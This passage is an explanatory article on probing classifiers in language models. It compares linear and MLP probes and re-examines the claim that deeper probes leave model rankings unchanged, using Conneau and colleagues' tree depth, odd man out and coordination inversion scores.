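# Simple and deeper probing classifiers: how the choice of probe affects probing scores and model comparisons

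## What a probing classifier is and why most are linear

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal vectors of a larger neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence's main verb, or the depth of its parse tree (the branching diagram of its grammar). The larger network, called the encoder here, has already been trained on a different task, such as translation, and its weights stay frozen while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers take this as evidence that the encoder's vectors carry information about that property.

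The method spread through research on language between 2016 and 2019, according to a survey of interpretability work by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its names included "diagnostic classifiers" and "auxiliary prediction tasks". Alain and Bengio (2016) used the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on images and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison is imperfect because a probe, unlike a thermometer, learns, and a probe of a different design may give a different reading from the same vector.

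### The procedure

The tree depth task of Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, shows the steps. They began with an encoder that turns a sentence into one vector, such as a recurrent network trained to translate English into French. They took 100,000 training sentences from a collection of books, plus 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, and used an automatic parser to get the depth of each sentence's parse tree. Depths ranged from 5 to 12, giving eight classes. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so they chose the sentences to break the link between length and depth. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by detecting length alone. They then trained a probe to predict the depth from the vector and scored it on the test sentences.

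The encoder never changes, so it needs to process each example only once. Alain and Bengio stored one image network's vectors on disk and could then feed a probe 6,000 examples a second, compared with about 100 when they reran the network each time.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure more formally. An encoder *f* produces a vector *f*ₗ(*x*) for input *x* at layer *l*, and a probe *g* maps that vector to a predicted property. The resulting score depends on the probe, the encoder and the data used to train each of them. An accuracy of 87.8% therefore means little alone, and most studies compare scores instead. For example, Shi and colleagues (2016) trained logistic regression probes on different layers of translation systems and concluded that lower layers preserve local grammatical features while upper layers hold more global information. Comparisons like this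 may not hold if a different probe would rank the layers differently.

### Linear and multilayer probes

Write *h* for the encoder's vector, a list of *d* numbers. The usual linear probe is logistic regression:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row of *d* weights for each class, and *b* has one constant for each class. To score a class, the probe multiplies each coordinate of *h* by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the class's constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

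An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer between the vector and the class scores. With a single hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as:

*p* = softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

Here *g* is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, rather than Belinkov's probe. *W*₁ computes weighted sums, called hidden units, *g* zeroes the negative ones, and *W*₂ combines the results into class scores. Without *g*, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the probe would be linear again. A deeper probe repeats the step, as in softmax(*W*₃ *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))).

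MLP probes have no standard hidden-layer size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes recent language models, uses an MLP with 64 hidden units. Conneau and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200, and Hewitt and Liang used 1,000 by default. With an input vector of 1,024 coordinates and 45 classes, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million.

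In a linear probe, a change in one coordinate moves a class score by the same amount whatever the other coordinates are. An MLP can make the effect of one coordinate depend on another. Suppose one coordinate, *s*, is +1 when a sentence's subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, a second, *v*, records the same for the verb, and the probe must predict whether the two agree. A linear probe computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*v* + *b*, which should be positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. The results for the two agreeing cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The results for the two disagreeing cases also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. Both cannot be true, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. An MLP needs only two hidden units, *g*(*s* + *v*) and *g*(−*s* − *v*), whose sum is 2 when subject and verb agree and 0 when they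 do not.

A linear probe can classify points in some curved arrangements but not in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and others in which a recurrent network stored a word's position in concentric rings. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear probe can still identify the day. It cannot separate concentric rings, because the outer ring surrounds the inner one.

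### The claim in the 2018 survey

Belinkov and Glass (2018) write in their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, that the probe is usually a simple classifier such as logistic regression. They report that a few studies compared classifiers and found that deeper ones score better overall but "do not alter the respective trends when comparing different models or components", citing a 2016 paper by Qian and colleagues and Belinkov's doctoral thesis. They add, from Conneau and colleagues, that a deeper probe helps most on tasks that need more nuanced linguistic knowledge, such as tree depth and coordination inversion (telling whether someone has swapped the two halves of a sentence).

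The paragraph ends with the claim that, given how common the approach is, "it appears that better theoretical or empirical foundations are in place". The intended meaning is almost certainly that better foundations are needed, not that they already exist, because the same sentence criticizes researchers for usually taking the approach for granted.

It was open to dispute at the time whether most probes were simple. A year later, Hewitt and Liang wrote that MLP probes were "at least as popular" as linear ones and named five studies, including one by Belinkov and colleagues and one by Conneau and colleagues. Linear probes seem to have become relatively more common since then. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call them "especially common".

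In 2021, Belinkov restated the claim about trends more precisely, saying that if one representation outscores another under one probe, it also does so under others. He qualified the finding with "somewhat anecdotally" and warned that the order may flip under other measures, such as selectivity, which subtracts what a probe can achieve by memorizing. Researchers still rely on the claim despite the limited evidence. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), for example, report in a footnote to *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* that they kept linear probes because MLP probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments.

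### Why researchers choose linear probes

One reason researchers use linear probes is to learn what information is easy to extract from a vector, not just what information it contains. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) give this reason in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, and Alain and Bengio make the argument for it. Each layer of an image network computes its vector from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the picture's class than the earlier layer did. Yet when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed, because the later layers held the information in a form that a linear probe could use more easily. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as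 much information, but only the photograph would warn someone of the lion in time. A probe of unlimited power would do at least as well on the raw pixels as on any later layer, so using it to compare layers would be pointless.

Another reason is that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector preserves everything about its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) chose a linear probe because they wanted the probe to read information out and the network to do the computing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses logistic regression for nearly the same reason and aims to ensure that success reflects the representation. Linear probes can't fully ensure this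 because they can memorize too, though less than more powerful probes.

Hupkes and colleagues also had a reason for using linear probes that came from how their network works. They studied small recurrent networks that evaluate nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). The hidden state of such a network feeds directly into a linear output layer, so a linear probe can reasonably be expected to find what the network has computed. The values of the network's gates, which control how much it remembers from step to step, pass through a multiplication and a non-linear function before they affect anything, so a probe for them should arguably be non-linear too. But Hupkes and colleagues warn that such a probe might infer features that the network does not use. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) argues more generally that later layers can, in principle,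 easily decode whatever a linear probe can. Later layers may still ignore a property that a linear probe reads perfectly, and since they have non-linear functions of their own, they may also use one that a linear probe misses.

Training is simpler too. Fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score is unlikely to be due to the optimizer. Alain and Bengio listed the loss of convexity as a drawback of multilayer probes, which they thought it premature to use. With an MLP, the researcher must also choose the number of hidden units and usually a way to limit overfitting, and these choices affect the score. Deeper probes tend to score higher, but there are exceptions. Conneau and colleagues tuned their MLP separately for each task, but logistic regression still consistently beat it at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence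 contains, so they reported the logistic regression scores for that task instead. Perhaps 200 hidden units were too few for 1,000 classes. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, also found that an MLP scored lower than logistic regression on simple word-count vectors (0.218 versus 0.359).

More recently, researchers have justified linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the theory that networks represent features as directions in the space of their vectors. If that were true of every feature, a linear probe would be the right tool. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis simply assume it in order to justify linear tools, including probes. They argue that the hypothesis can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and that support found in one setting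 may not carry over to another. On that view, the hypothesis cannot justify linear probes in general, and a researcher who wants to rely on it has to check the case at hand, for example with a non-linear probe.

Lee and Kondor try to derive the choice of probe family from first principles. Two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer vectors that differ by a change of coordinates, so they require that a family of probes not favour one set of coordinates over the other. They also require the family to be "shallow", meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite set. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, and would solve the agreement example above. The result gives a principled reason to use linear probes,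 but does not favour them over degree 2. Their definition of "shallow" rules out MLPs, and a researcher who prefers another definition need not accept that.

### Why some choose deeper ones

Conneau and colleagues made their training sets large so that they could train multilayer probes, "in case the relevant properties are non-linearly encoded". Multilayer probes are most justified when a linear probe fails. Liu and colleagues note that such a failure could mean either that the vector does not contain the information or that the probe lacks the capacity to extract it. The linear probe's score alone is not enough to determine which. They therefore tried an MLP on several tasks where their linear probe had done poorly, and scores went up.

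A deeper probe can also fail to extract information that a vector contains. One of Conneau and colleagues' encoders had learned to reproduce its input sentence from the vector, so the vector should hold most of the words. Yet a probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the same architecture with random weights. They suggest that training had stored the words in a complex way, not easily readable "by our MLP". The published figures for this task come from logistic regression, but the MLP, the deeper probe, did worse, so neither probe extracted most of the information.

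### Score, gap and ranking

A change of probe can alter an encoder's score, the gap between two encoders, or their ranking, and the survey's claim is safe only if these are kept apart. Call the deeper probe's score minus the linear probe's score the probe gain. Then, for encoders A and B:

gap under the deeper probe = gap under the linear probe + (gain of A − gain of B)

If model A outscores model B with a linear probe, A keeps its lead with a deeper probe unless B's gain from the switch exceeds A's by at least the original gap. In the invented scores below, A starts with a four-point lead.

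| Invented case | A, linear → deeper | B, linear → deeper | Gap, A − B | Leader under the deeper probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 70 → 75 | 66 → 71 | 4 → 4 | A |
| B gains 3 points more | 70 → 73 | 66 → 72 | 4 → 1 | A |
| B gains 6 points more | 70 → 72 | 66 → 74 | 4 → −2 | B |

A deeper probe reverses the order of two encoders if the lower-scoring one gains enough more than the other to overtake it. Adding 20 points to both leaves the order unchanged, while a gain of half a point can reverse it if the encoders were close. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech scores include a small reversal. Under a linear probe, the second layer of a language model called ELMo beat an untrained encoder by 96.6% to 96.3%. Under an MLP, the untrained encoder led by 97.1% to 97.0%, because it had gained 0.8 points and ELMo's layer only 0.4. Both leads are too small to support much of a conclusion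 about which encoder is better.

"The trends stay the same" is therefore a strong finding only when the encoders' scores were close to begin with. It also matters what an author means by a trend. Belinkov's 2021 version is about the order of the scores. A claim that layer 10 is *much* better than layer 2 is also about the size of the gap, which a deeper probe can shrink without changing the order.

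With more than two encoders, a rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. The usual one is Spearman's. Rank the *n* encoders under each probe, take the difference *d* between each encoder's two ranks, and compute:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This form assumes no ties. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a deeper probe swaps the top two of five encoders and leaves the others in place. Two of the squared differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If instead the best encoder drops to last and the others each move up one place, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0.

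In this example, the two probes disagree about which encoder is best, which may be all the researcher wanted to know, even though ρ is as high as 0.9. ρ also depends on which encoders are compared. It would be −1 for the top two alone, and the three weaker encoders, which both probes rank the same, raise it to 0.9. Because the formula uses only ranks, a swap between encoders a tenth of a point apart counts as much as a swap between encoders ten points apart.

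## Tree depth and coordination inversion: what the deeper probe gained

Belinkov and Glass took their point about tree depth and coordination inversion from a short remark in an appendix by Conneau and colleagues. The appendix repeats the paper's main experiment on the same ten tasks and 24 encoders, with logistic regression in place of an MLP. Subtracting the logistic regression accuracies from the MLP accuracies therefore gives the probe gain for each encoder and task. Conneau and colleagues published only the accuracies, and the gains, rank correlations and error estimates below are calculated from them.

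The remark is about one encoder, a recurrent network trained to translate English into French. Switching from logistic regression to an MLP raised its score by 6.0 points on tree depth, 3.6 on coordination inversion and 3.3 on the semantic odd man out task. Conneau and colleagues identify these as the tasks with gains above 3 points and say they arguably require "the most nuanced linguistic knowledge". The survey mentions only the first two and doesn't say that the remark was about a single encoder.

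Such a gain may occur because the encoder stores the property in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. Alternatively, the MLP may be better at inferring the property from simpler cues, such as which words the sentence contains, in which case it should outscore the linear probe on almost any encoder.

### The ten tasks

Two of the tasks are about surface facts: which of six ranges the sentence's length falls in, and which of 1,000 words it contains. Three are about syntax: tree depth, bigram shift and top constituents. In bigram shift, the probe must tell whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, as in "This new was information", an example from Conneau and colleagues' conference slides. In top constituents, it must identify which of 20 patterns of phrases, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, makes up the top level of the parse. Conneau and colleagues call the other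 five tasks semantic. These are the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, odd man out and coordination inversion.

Tree depth is the length of the longest path from the top of the parse tree down to a word. One of Conneau and colleagues' examples has 22 words and punctuation marks but is only 5 levels deep. It begins "But right now, for the time being", lists three subjects, and ends "were my business". Lists and commas make a sentence longer without adding levels. Its deepest word, "business", is in a noun phrase within a verb phrase within the sentence. A probe given only the sentence's length gets 18.1% right, barely more than the 17.9% from always guessing the most common depth.

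The coordination inversion sentences consist of two clauses joined by a word such as "but". Half are intact, like "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". In the other half, the clauses are swapped, which would turn that sentence into "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". Both versions are grammatical, but the inverted one is odd because "each one" comes before the memories it refers to. To tell them apart, the probe therefore needs some information about how the clauses relate.

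For the odd man out task, Conneau and colleagues replaced a random noun or verb in some of the sentences, and the probe must tell whether a sentence was altered. In one altered sentence, the narrator "wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". They chose replacements that form word pairs with their neighbours about as common as the original pairs, so that an unusual pair would not reveal the change. Some altered sentences are still acceptable, such as "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", where the original had "cork".

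People find these tasks hard too. The majority vote of crowd workers was right for 85.0% of the coordination inversion sentences and 81.2% of the odd man out sentences. The corresponding figure for tree depth, 84.0%, is the share of 200 sentences whose automatic parser labels one author judged correct, so about one tree depth label in six is wrong.

Researchers still use these tasks, but not always with the same probe. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) includes tree depth and coordination inversion in English, French and Chinese, and uses an MLP with 128 hidden units. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) uses 100 hidden units and eight of the ten tasks. It leaves out bigram shift and odd man out because their altered sentences may confuse the parser its encoder relies on. *Abstraction Induces the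 Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) trains linear probes on each layer of its language models. Changing the probe moved the French encoder's tree depth score by 6 points, so scores from studies like these are not directly comparable.

### The encoders and the two probes

Conneau and colleagues used three network designs. Two are bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions and produce a vector for each word. BiLSTM-last keeps the last of these vectors, and BiLSTM-max keeps the largest value of each coordinate across all the words. The third design is a convolutional network.

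They trained each design in seven ways. Three versions learned to translate English into French, German or Finnish, using about 2 million sentences. An autoencoder learned to reproduce its input, Seq2Tree to generate the sentence's parse tree, and SkipThought to predict the next sentence in a book. The seventh, NLI (natural language inference), learned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An eighth version kept its random weights, but it still started from fastText word vectors, which had already been trained on a large amount of text and so contained some information about words.

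The survey's "deeper classifier" was an MLP with at most 200 hidden units and a sigmoid activation rather than ReLU. Conneau and colleagues tuned the number of hidden units. To reduce overfitting, they also tuned a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They list no tuned settings for logistic regression, so part of the MLP's gain may come from tuning.

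The table gives the accuracy of each BiLSTM-max encoder in percent, first with logistic regression and then with the MLP.

| Encoder | Tree depth | Odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.1 → 46.2 (+3.1) | 73.0 → 73.3 (+0.3) | 69.1 → 68.3 (−0.8) |
| Autoencoder | 42.3 → 45.5 (+3.2) | 73.0 → 73.4 (+0.4) | 70.9 → 71.7 (+0.8) |
| French translation | 45.7 → 51.7 (+6.0) | 69.9 → 73.2 (+3.3) | 71.8 → 75.4 (+3.6) |
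| German translation | 46.9 → 52.3 (+5.4) | 71.3 → 73.4 (+2.1) | 73.5 → 76.2 (+2.7) |
| Finnish translation | 45.8 → 50.9 (+5.1) | 71.9 → 73.2 (+1.3) | 72.8 → 75.4 (+2.6) |
| Seq2Tree | 54.6 → 63.8 (+9.2) | 68.6 → 73.2 (+4.6) | 69.8 → 71.9 (+2.1) |
| SkipThought | 42.7 → 44.6 (+1.9) | 70.3 → 73.6 (+3.3) | 70.1 → 71.0 (+0.9) |
| NLI | 38.5 → 41.6 (+3.1) | 59.5 → 62.1 (+2.6) | 64.9 → 66.8 (+1.9) |

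With 10,000 test sentences, an accuracy *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10,000), which is about 0.45 points when *p* is 72%. If the errors of two such scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.64 points and a 95% margin of about ±1.3 points. The margin for a probe gain is probably smaller, because both probes are tested on the same sentences and tend to fail on the same ones. The French encoder's three gains are all well outside this margin. The untrained encoder's loss of 0.8 points on coordination inversion could be due to chance.

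This estimate does not include variation from the random starting weights. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, created five versions of each of their random encoders, and the scores of their random LSTMs had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points on ten other tasks. Conneau and colleagues do not report this variation, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

### Which tasks gained most

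The 3-point cut-off in the remark is arbitrary. The French encoder gained 2.8 points on object number, and sampling error could easily explain the difference between that and the 3.3-point gain on odd man out. The survey's pair, tree depth and coordination inversion, is better supported, since these tasks have the two largest gains for all six LSTM encoders trained on translation, three of each design.

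Tree depth and coordination inversion also have the two largest gains for the convolutional encoder trained on German translation, but not for most other encoders. The untrained, SkipThought and NLI versions of BiLSTM-max gained most on sentence length (7.1, 6.4 and 6.6 points), which requires no linguistic knowledge. Averaged over the eight BiLSTM-max encoders, the gain was 4.6 points on tree depth, 3.2 on sentence length and only 1.7 on coordination inversion, which ranked seventh of the nine tasks with scores from both probes (for word content, both tables give the logistic regression score). The survey's general statement that tasks requiring nuanced linguistic knowledge gain the most does not fit these averages.

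The order also depends on how one measures a gain. A six-point gain on tree depth, where scores start near 45%, may not mean the same as a six-point gain on a task where they start near 90%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from some simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about four-fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling.

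For the French encoder, the score from always guessing the most common class can serve as a rough floor and the human score as a rough ceiling. The MLP's gain over the linear probe is 9% of that range on tree depth, 10% on coordination inversion and 11% on odd man out. These gains are still larger than the 8% on object number, but tree depth no longer stands out. As a share of the linear probe's errors, the gain is largest on object number (20%) and subject number (18%), compared with 13% on coordination inversion and 11% on tree depth. The human scores are poor ceilings for the number tasks because several encoders beat them. Conneau and colleagues think Seq2Tree beat them by learning to copy the parser's mistakes.

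### The untrained encoder as a control

The untrained encoder is a rough test of the two explanations. Its weights are random, so it cannot have learned to store tree depth in any form. If an MLP still beats a linear probe on its vectors, the gain comes from the probe, the word vectors or the accidental effects of a random network.

On tree depth, the untrained BiLSTM-max encoder gained 3.1 points and the French encoder gained 6.0. On coordination inversion, the untrained encoder gained nothing and the French encoder gained 3.6. This suggests that a more powerful probe alone accounts for perhaps half of the gain on tree depth but little of the gain on coordination inversion. BiLSTM-last shows the same pattern. Its untrained version gained 3.9 points on tree depth and lost 0.2 on coordination inversion, while its French version gained 6.6 and 5.1. The convolutional network does not provide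 another check because its untrained scores are the same in both tables for nine of the ten tasks, which may be a copying error.

Conneau and colleagues also tested a much simpler baseline, the average of a sentence's word vectors, often called a bag of vectors. The average ignores word order, so it cannot contain a parse tree. Yet its tree depth score rose from 32.3% to 37.1% with the MLP, and this 4.8-point gain was larger than the untrained encoder's.

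One possible reason is that an average shows roughly what proportion of the words are, say, conjunctions, while depth depends more on how many there are. Getting the number requires multiplying the proportion by the sentence's length, which a linear probe cannot do but an MLP can approximate. The MLP also predicts length from the average more accurately than the linear probe (66.6% versus 54.8%). The scores cannot confirm that the MLP worked this way, but they show that it can outscore a linear probe on tree depth even when the average contains no parse tree.

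On coordination inversion, the bag of vectors' score rose from 52.7% to 54.8% with the MLP. Swapping two clauses leaves the words unchanged, so if a random half of the sentences were inverted, no probe could do better than chance on an average of word vectors. A score of 54.8% is more than nine standard errors above 50%. The intact and inverted sentences must therefore differ slightly in the words they contain, and the MLP can use the difference.

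The next table shows the French encoder's gain minus each baseline's gain. A positive number means the French encoder gained more. The margin of error is roughly ±2 points, since each entry combines four accuracies.

| Task | BiLSTM-max, French minus untrained | BiLSTM-last, French minus untrained | BiLSTM-max French minus bag of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Odd man out | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
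| Coordination inversion | 4.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Translation training clearly changed the gain from the deeper probe on both tree depth and coordination inversion, compared with an untrained encoder of the same design. No difference from the bag of vectors is larger than the margin of error. The untrained encoder is the closer match because its vectors also have the same number of coordinates as the trained encoder's. A bag of vectors has only 300 coordinates, so its linear probe has few weights and adding a hidden layer may help it more.

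Even with the better baseline, the subtraction is valid only if a more powerful probe adds the same number of points to both encoders' scores. It may not, because the French encoder starts 2.6 points higher on tree depth and the MLP may use different cues in that encoder's vectors.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a related problem with the common practice of subtracting a baseline's score from an encoder's. An encoder might store part of speech only for words that can have more than one, such as "play", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so this encoder would score below plain word vectors, and the subtraction would suggest that it adds nothing. They propose training one probe on the baseline's vector joined to the encoder's, and another on the baseline's vector joined to zeros. The difference between the two scores measures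 what the encoder adds, without penalizing it for lacking information the baseline already has. When they applied this method to the two upper layers of the language model ELMo, with the word vectors as the baseline, the first layer's lead over the second on coarse part-of-speech tags halved.

Hewitt and colleagues used only linear probes, but their method could also be used with an MLP. A researcher could join the French encoder's vector to the untrained encoder's and test whether the French vector adds more for an MLP than for a linear probe. Conneau and colleagues' tables don't show this, because each probe received only one encoder's vector.

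The MLP may have gained little on the untrained encoder because that encoder already gave the linear probe non-linear features. A random LSTM projects its input non-linearly into a space with many dimensions, and Wieting and Kiela build on a 1965 result by Thomas Cover that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after such a projection. An MLP's hidden layer also computes non-linear features, but it is trained for the task. If so, the subtraction makes the probe's own contribution look smaller than it is. The bag of vectors is a plain average with no such features, and the MLP gained more on it in all three tasks.

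The subtraction suggests that translation training stored something about clause order that a linear probe could not fully extract. The evidence for tree depth is weaker, since order-blind vectors gained almost as much as the French encoder. The subtraction cannot show, for either task, how much of the gain comes from the encoder and how much from the probe.

### What happened to the rankings

The survey's other claim, that a deeper probe leaves trends unchanged, fits two of the three tasks. Spearman's correlation between the two probes' rankings of the eight BiLSTM-max encoders is 0.95 for tree depth, 0.92 for coordination inversion and 0.56 for odd man out. (Where encoders tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the correlation is the ordinary one between the two lists of ranks.)

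On tree depth, the French and Finnish encoders swap adjacent ranks, as do the autoencoder and SkipThought. The scores in each pair are within sampling error of each other. On coordination inversion, the main change is that Seq2Tree rises from sixth to fourth. Without Seq2Tree, the correlation would be 0.99.

Switching from logistic regression to the MLP changed the gaps between encoders much more than their order. The French encoder's lead over the untrained one grew from 2.7 to 7.1 points on coordination inversion and from 2.6 to 5.5 points on tree depth. Someone who used only logistic regression would conclude that learning to translate added little to what a random network already provides. With the MLP, the benefit looks more than twice as large.

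On odd man out, the choice of probe changes the conclusion. With logistic regression, the untrained encoder beats all three translation encoders, and its 3.1-point lead over the French one is far outside sampling error. A researcher could conclude that training had destroyed information, or at least made it harder to read. With the MLP, the untrained and translation encoders all score between 73.2% and 73.4%, so training seems to have made no difference. The correlation of 0.56 overstates how well the two probes agree, because it depends heavily on NLI, which comes last with both. Without NLI, the correlation falls to 0.33, and even that means little because the other seven encoders are within 0.4 points of one another under the MLP, so their order is mostly noise.

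### A possible fault in the odd man out scores

A network with random weights can spot a misplaced word 73% of the time, which puzzled Conneau and colleagues. They noted that word order alone should not help, and that the untrained encoder's errors were hard to understand. In a comparison with human judgments, the probe using this encoder labeled 83% of the sentences as altered, although only about half were.

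Wieting and Kiela found a fault that may explain it. Programs process sentences in batches and fill out the shorter ones with zeros, called padding. If the encoder includes the padding when it takes the maximum, every negative coordinate of a padded sentence's vector becomes zero. SentEval, the toolkit that Conneau and colleagues released for such tests, sorts sentences by length before batching them, and in several datasets the extra zeros then fell mostly on one class. Among product reviews, 59% of the vectors were affected, and 82% of those belonged to positive reviews. A probe could therefore do well by detecting zeros. The published version of InferSent, an encoder with the BiLSTM-max design trained on NLI, had this fault. Wieting and Kiela trained their own version without it, which reached 83.4% accuracy on the product reviews, compared with 86.3% in the original paper.

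They did not check whether the same fault had affected Conneau and colleagues' probing scores, but their own results suggest it had. With the padding fixed, their random BiLSTM scored at chance (49.7%) on odd man out with logistic regression, compared with 73.0% for Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM-max. It also scored lower on tree depth (35.6% versus 43.1%) and coordination inversion (63.1% versus 69.1%). The two networks differ in size and word vectors, but this hardly seems enough to explain a 23-point gap.

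Other scores support this. Seven BiLSTM-max encoders with very different training reached almost exactly the same score under the MLP, while no BiLSTM-last encoder, which takes no maximum, exceeded 55.6%. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) ran the ten tasks on the language model BERT, using the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence. BERT's best layer for coordination inversion scored 78.7% on that task, more than any encoder in the table, but no layer exceeded 65.2% on odd man out. A random LSTM is unlikely to be better than BERT at noticing words that do not fit.

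If padding did leak the labels, the odd man out scores measure how well each probe can recover the leaked information. Logistic regression would be recovering it well from the untrained encoder and less well from the translation encoders, while the MLP would be recovering it about equally well from all of them. The choice of probe would still change how the encoders compare, but the differences would have little to do with language.

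BiLSTM-last is safer evidence, since this fault cannot affect it. Its rank correlation is 0.92 on tree depth, but only 0.78 on coordination inversion. With logistic regression, the untrained encoder beats Seq2Tree on coordination inversion, 64.5% to 63.4%. With the MLP, Seq2Tree leads 67.8% to 64.3%. The untrained encoder's 1.1-point lead under logistic regression is within sampling error, so the linear probe may have been unable to separate the two encoders rather than wrong about their order. The 4.6-point swing between the probes is far too large to be sampling error.

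## Comparisons on language models

Belinkov and Glass claim that a deeper probe leaves the trends between models unchanged. In support, they cite a work on word vectors in many languages and Belinkov's doctoral thesis, but not the study by Conneau and colleagues. Since then, researchers have compared simple and deeper probes on sentence encoders, multilingual models and large language models. Most report that their conclusions held, but few publish enough scores for a reader to check.

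### The two works behind the claim

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings*, probed word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. They compared vectors from three models. The C&W model learns from sequences of words, so it uses the order of a word's neighbours. Skip-gram learns by predicting a word's neighbours and ignores their order. The third model, an autoencoder, takes only a word's letters as input and learns to reproduce them. All the vectors have 64 coordinates, and the part-of-speech experiment covers 30 languages.

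For each language and property, Qian and colleagues trained their probes on 90% of the words and tested them on the rest. They fitted their linear probe, a matrix, by least squares rather than logistic regression. Their deeper probe was an MLP with four hidden layers of 50, 80, 80 and 50 units. Because the vectors are short, the MLP has only about 17,600 weights before its output layer, while a linear map to 17 part-of-speech tags has about 1,100.

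The paper compares the two probes in one footnote. According to it, the MLP did significantly better in every language, and the paper gives only the MLP's accuracies for lack of space. This supports the first half of the survey's claim, that deeper probes score higher, but not the second half, because readers cannot rank the three embeddings under the linear probe without its accuracies.

The MLP accuracies show how easily a different probe could have changed the ranking. On part of speech, C&W came first in every language (tying with skip-gram in Danish) and the autoencoder came last. In English, skip-gram scored 83.9% and the autoencoder 65.9%, so the linear probe would reverse their order only if skip-gram lost over 18 points more than the autoencoder did. In Russian, they scored 91.3% and 90.6%, so a difference of less than a point would be enough. Some of the smaller tasks have too little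 data to rank the models with any probe. Qian and colleagues had only 104 Bulgarian words labeled for grammatical case, and the three accuracies (63.6%, 54.6% and 81.8%) correspond to 7, 6 and 9 correct answers on 11 test words.

Belinkov wrote both the survey and its other source, and he later called the evidence somewhat anecdotal. The survey also doesn't specify how similar two trends must be, for example with a minimum rank correlation.

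### Four classifiers and six training sizes

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) measured the agreement between classifiers in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They wanted to probe encoders in languages with little labeled data, such as Georgian, so they first tested in English whether a smaller dataset or a different classifier would change the results.

The comparison covers seven sentence encoders. Three need no training beyond their word vectors: the average of a sentence's word vectors, a longer vector that joins their average, minimum and maximum, and an LSTM with random weights. The other four are InferSent, trained on NLI; QuickThought, a variant of SkipThought; LASER, taken from a multilingual translation system; and BERT, with its last-layer vectors averaged.

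Six of the nine tasks come from Conneau and colleagues: sentence length, word content, tree depth, bigram shift, top constituents and subject number. In the other three, the probe must tell whether a sentence contains a passive, whether its subject and verb agree, and how far apart the subject and verb are. The nine tasks do not include coordination inversion, so the study does not test the earlier result for that task.

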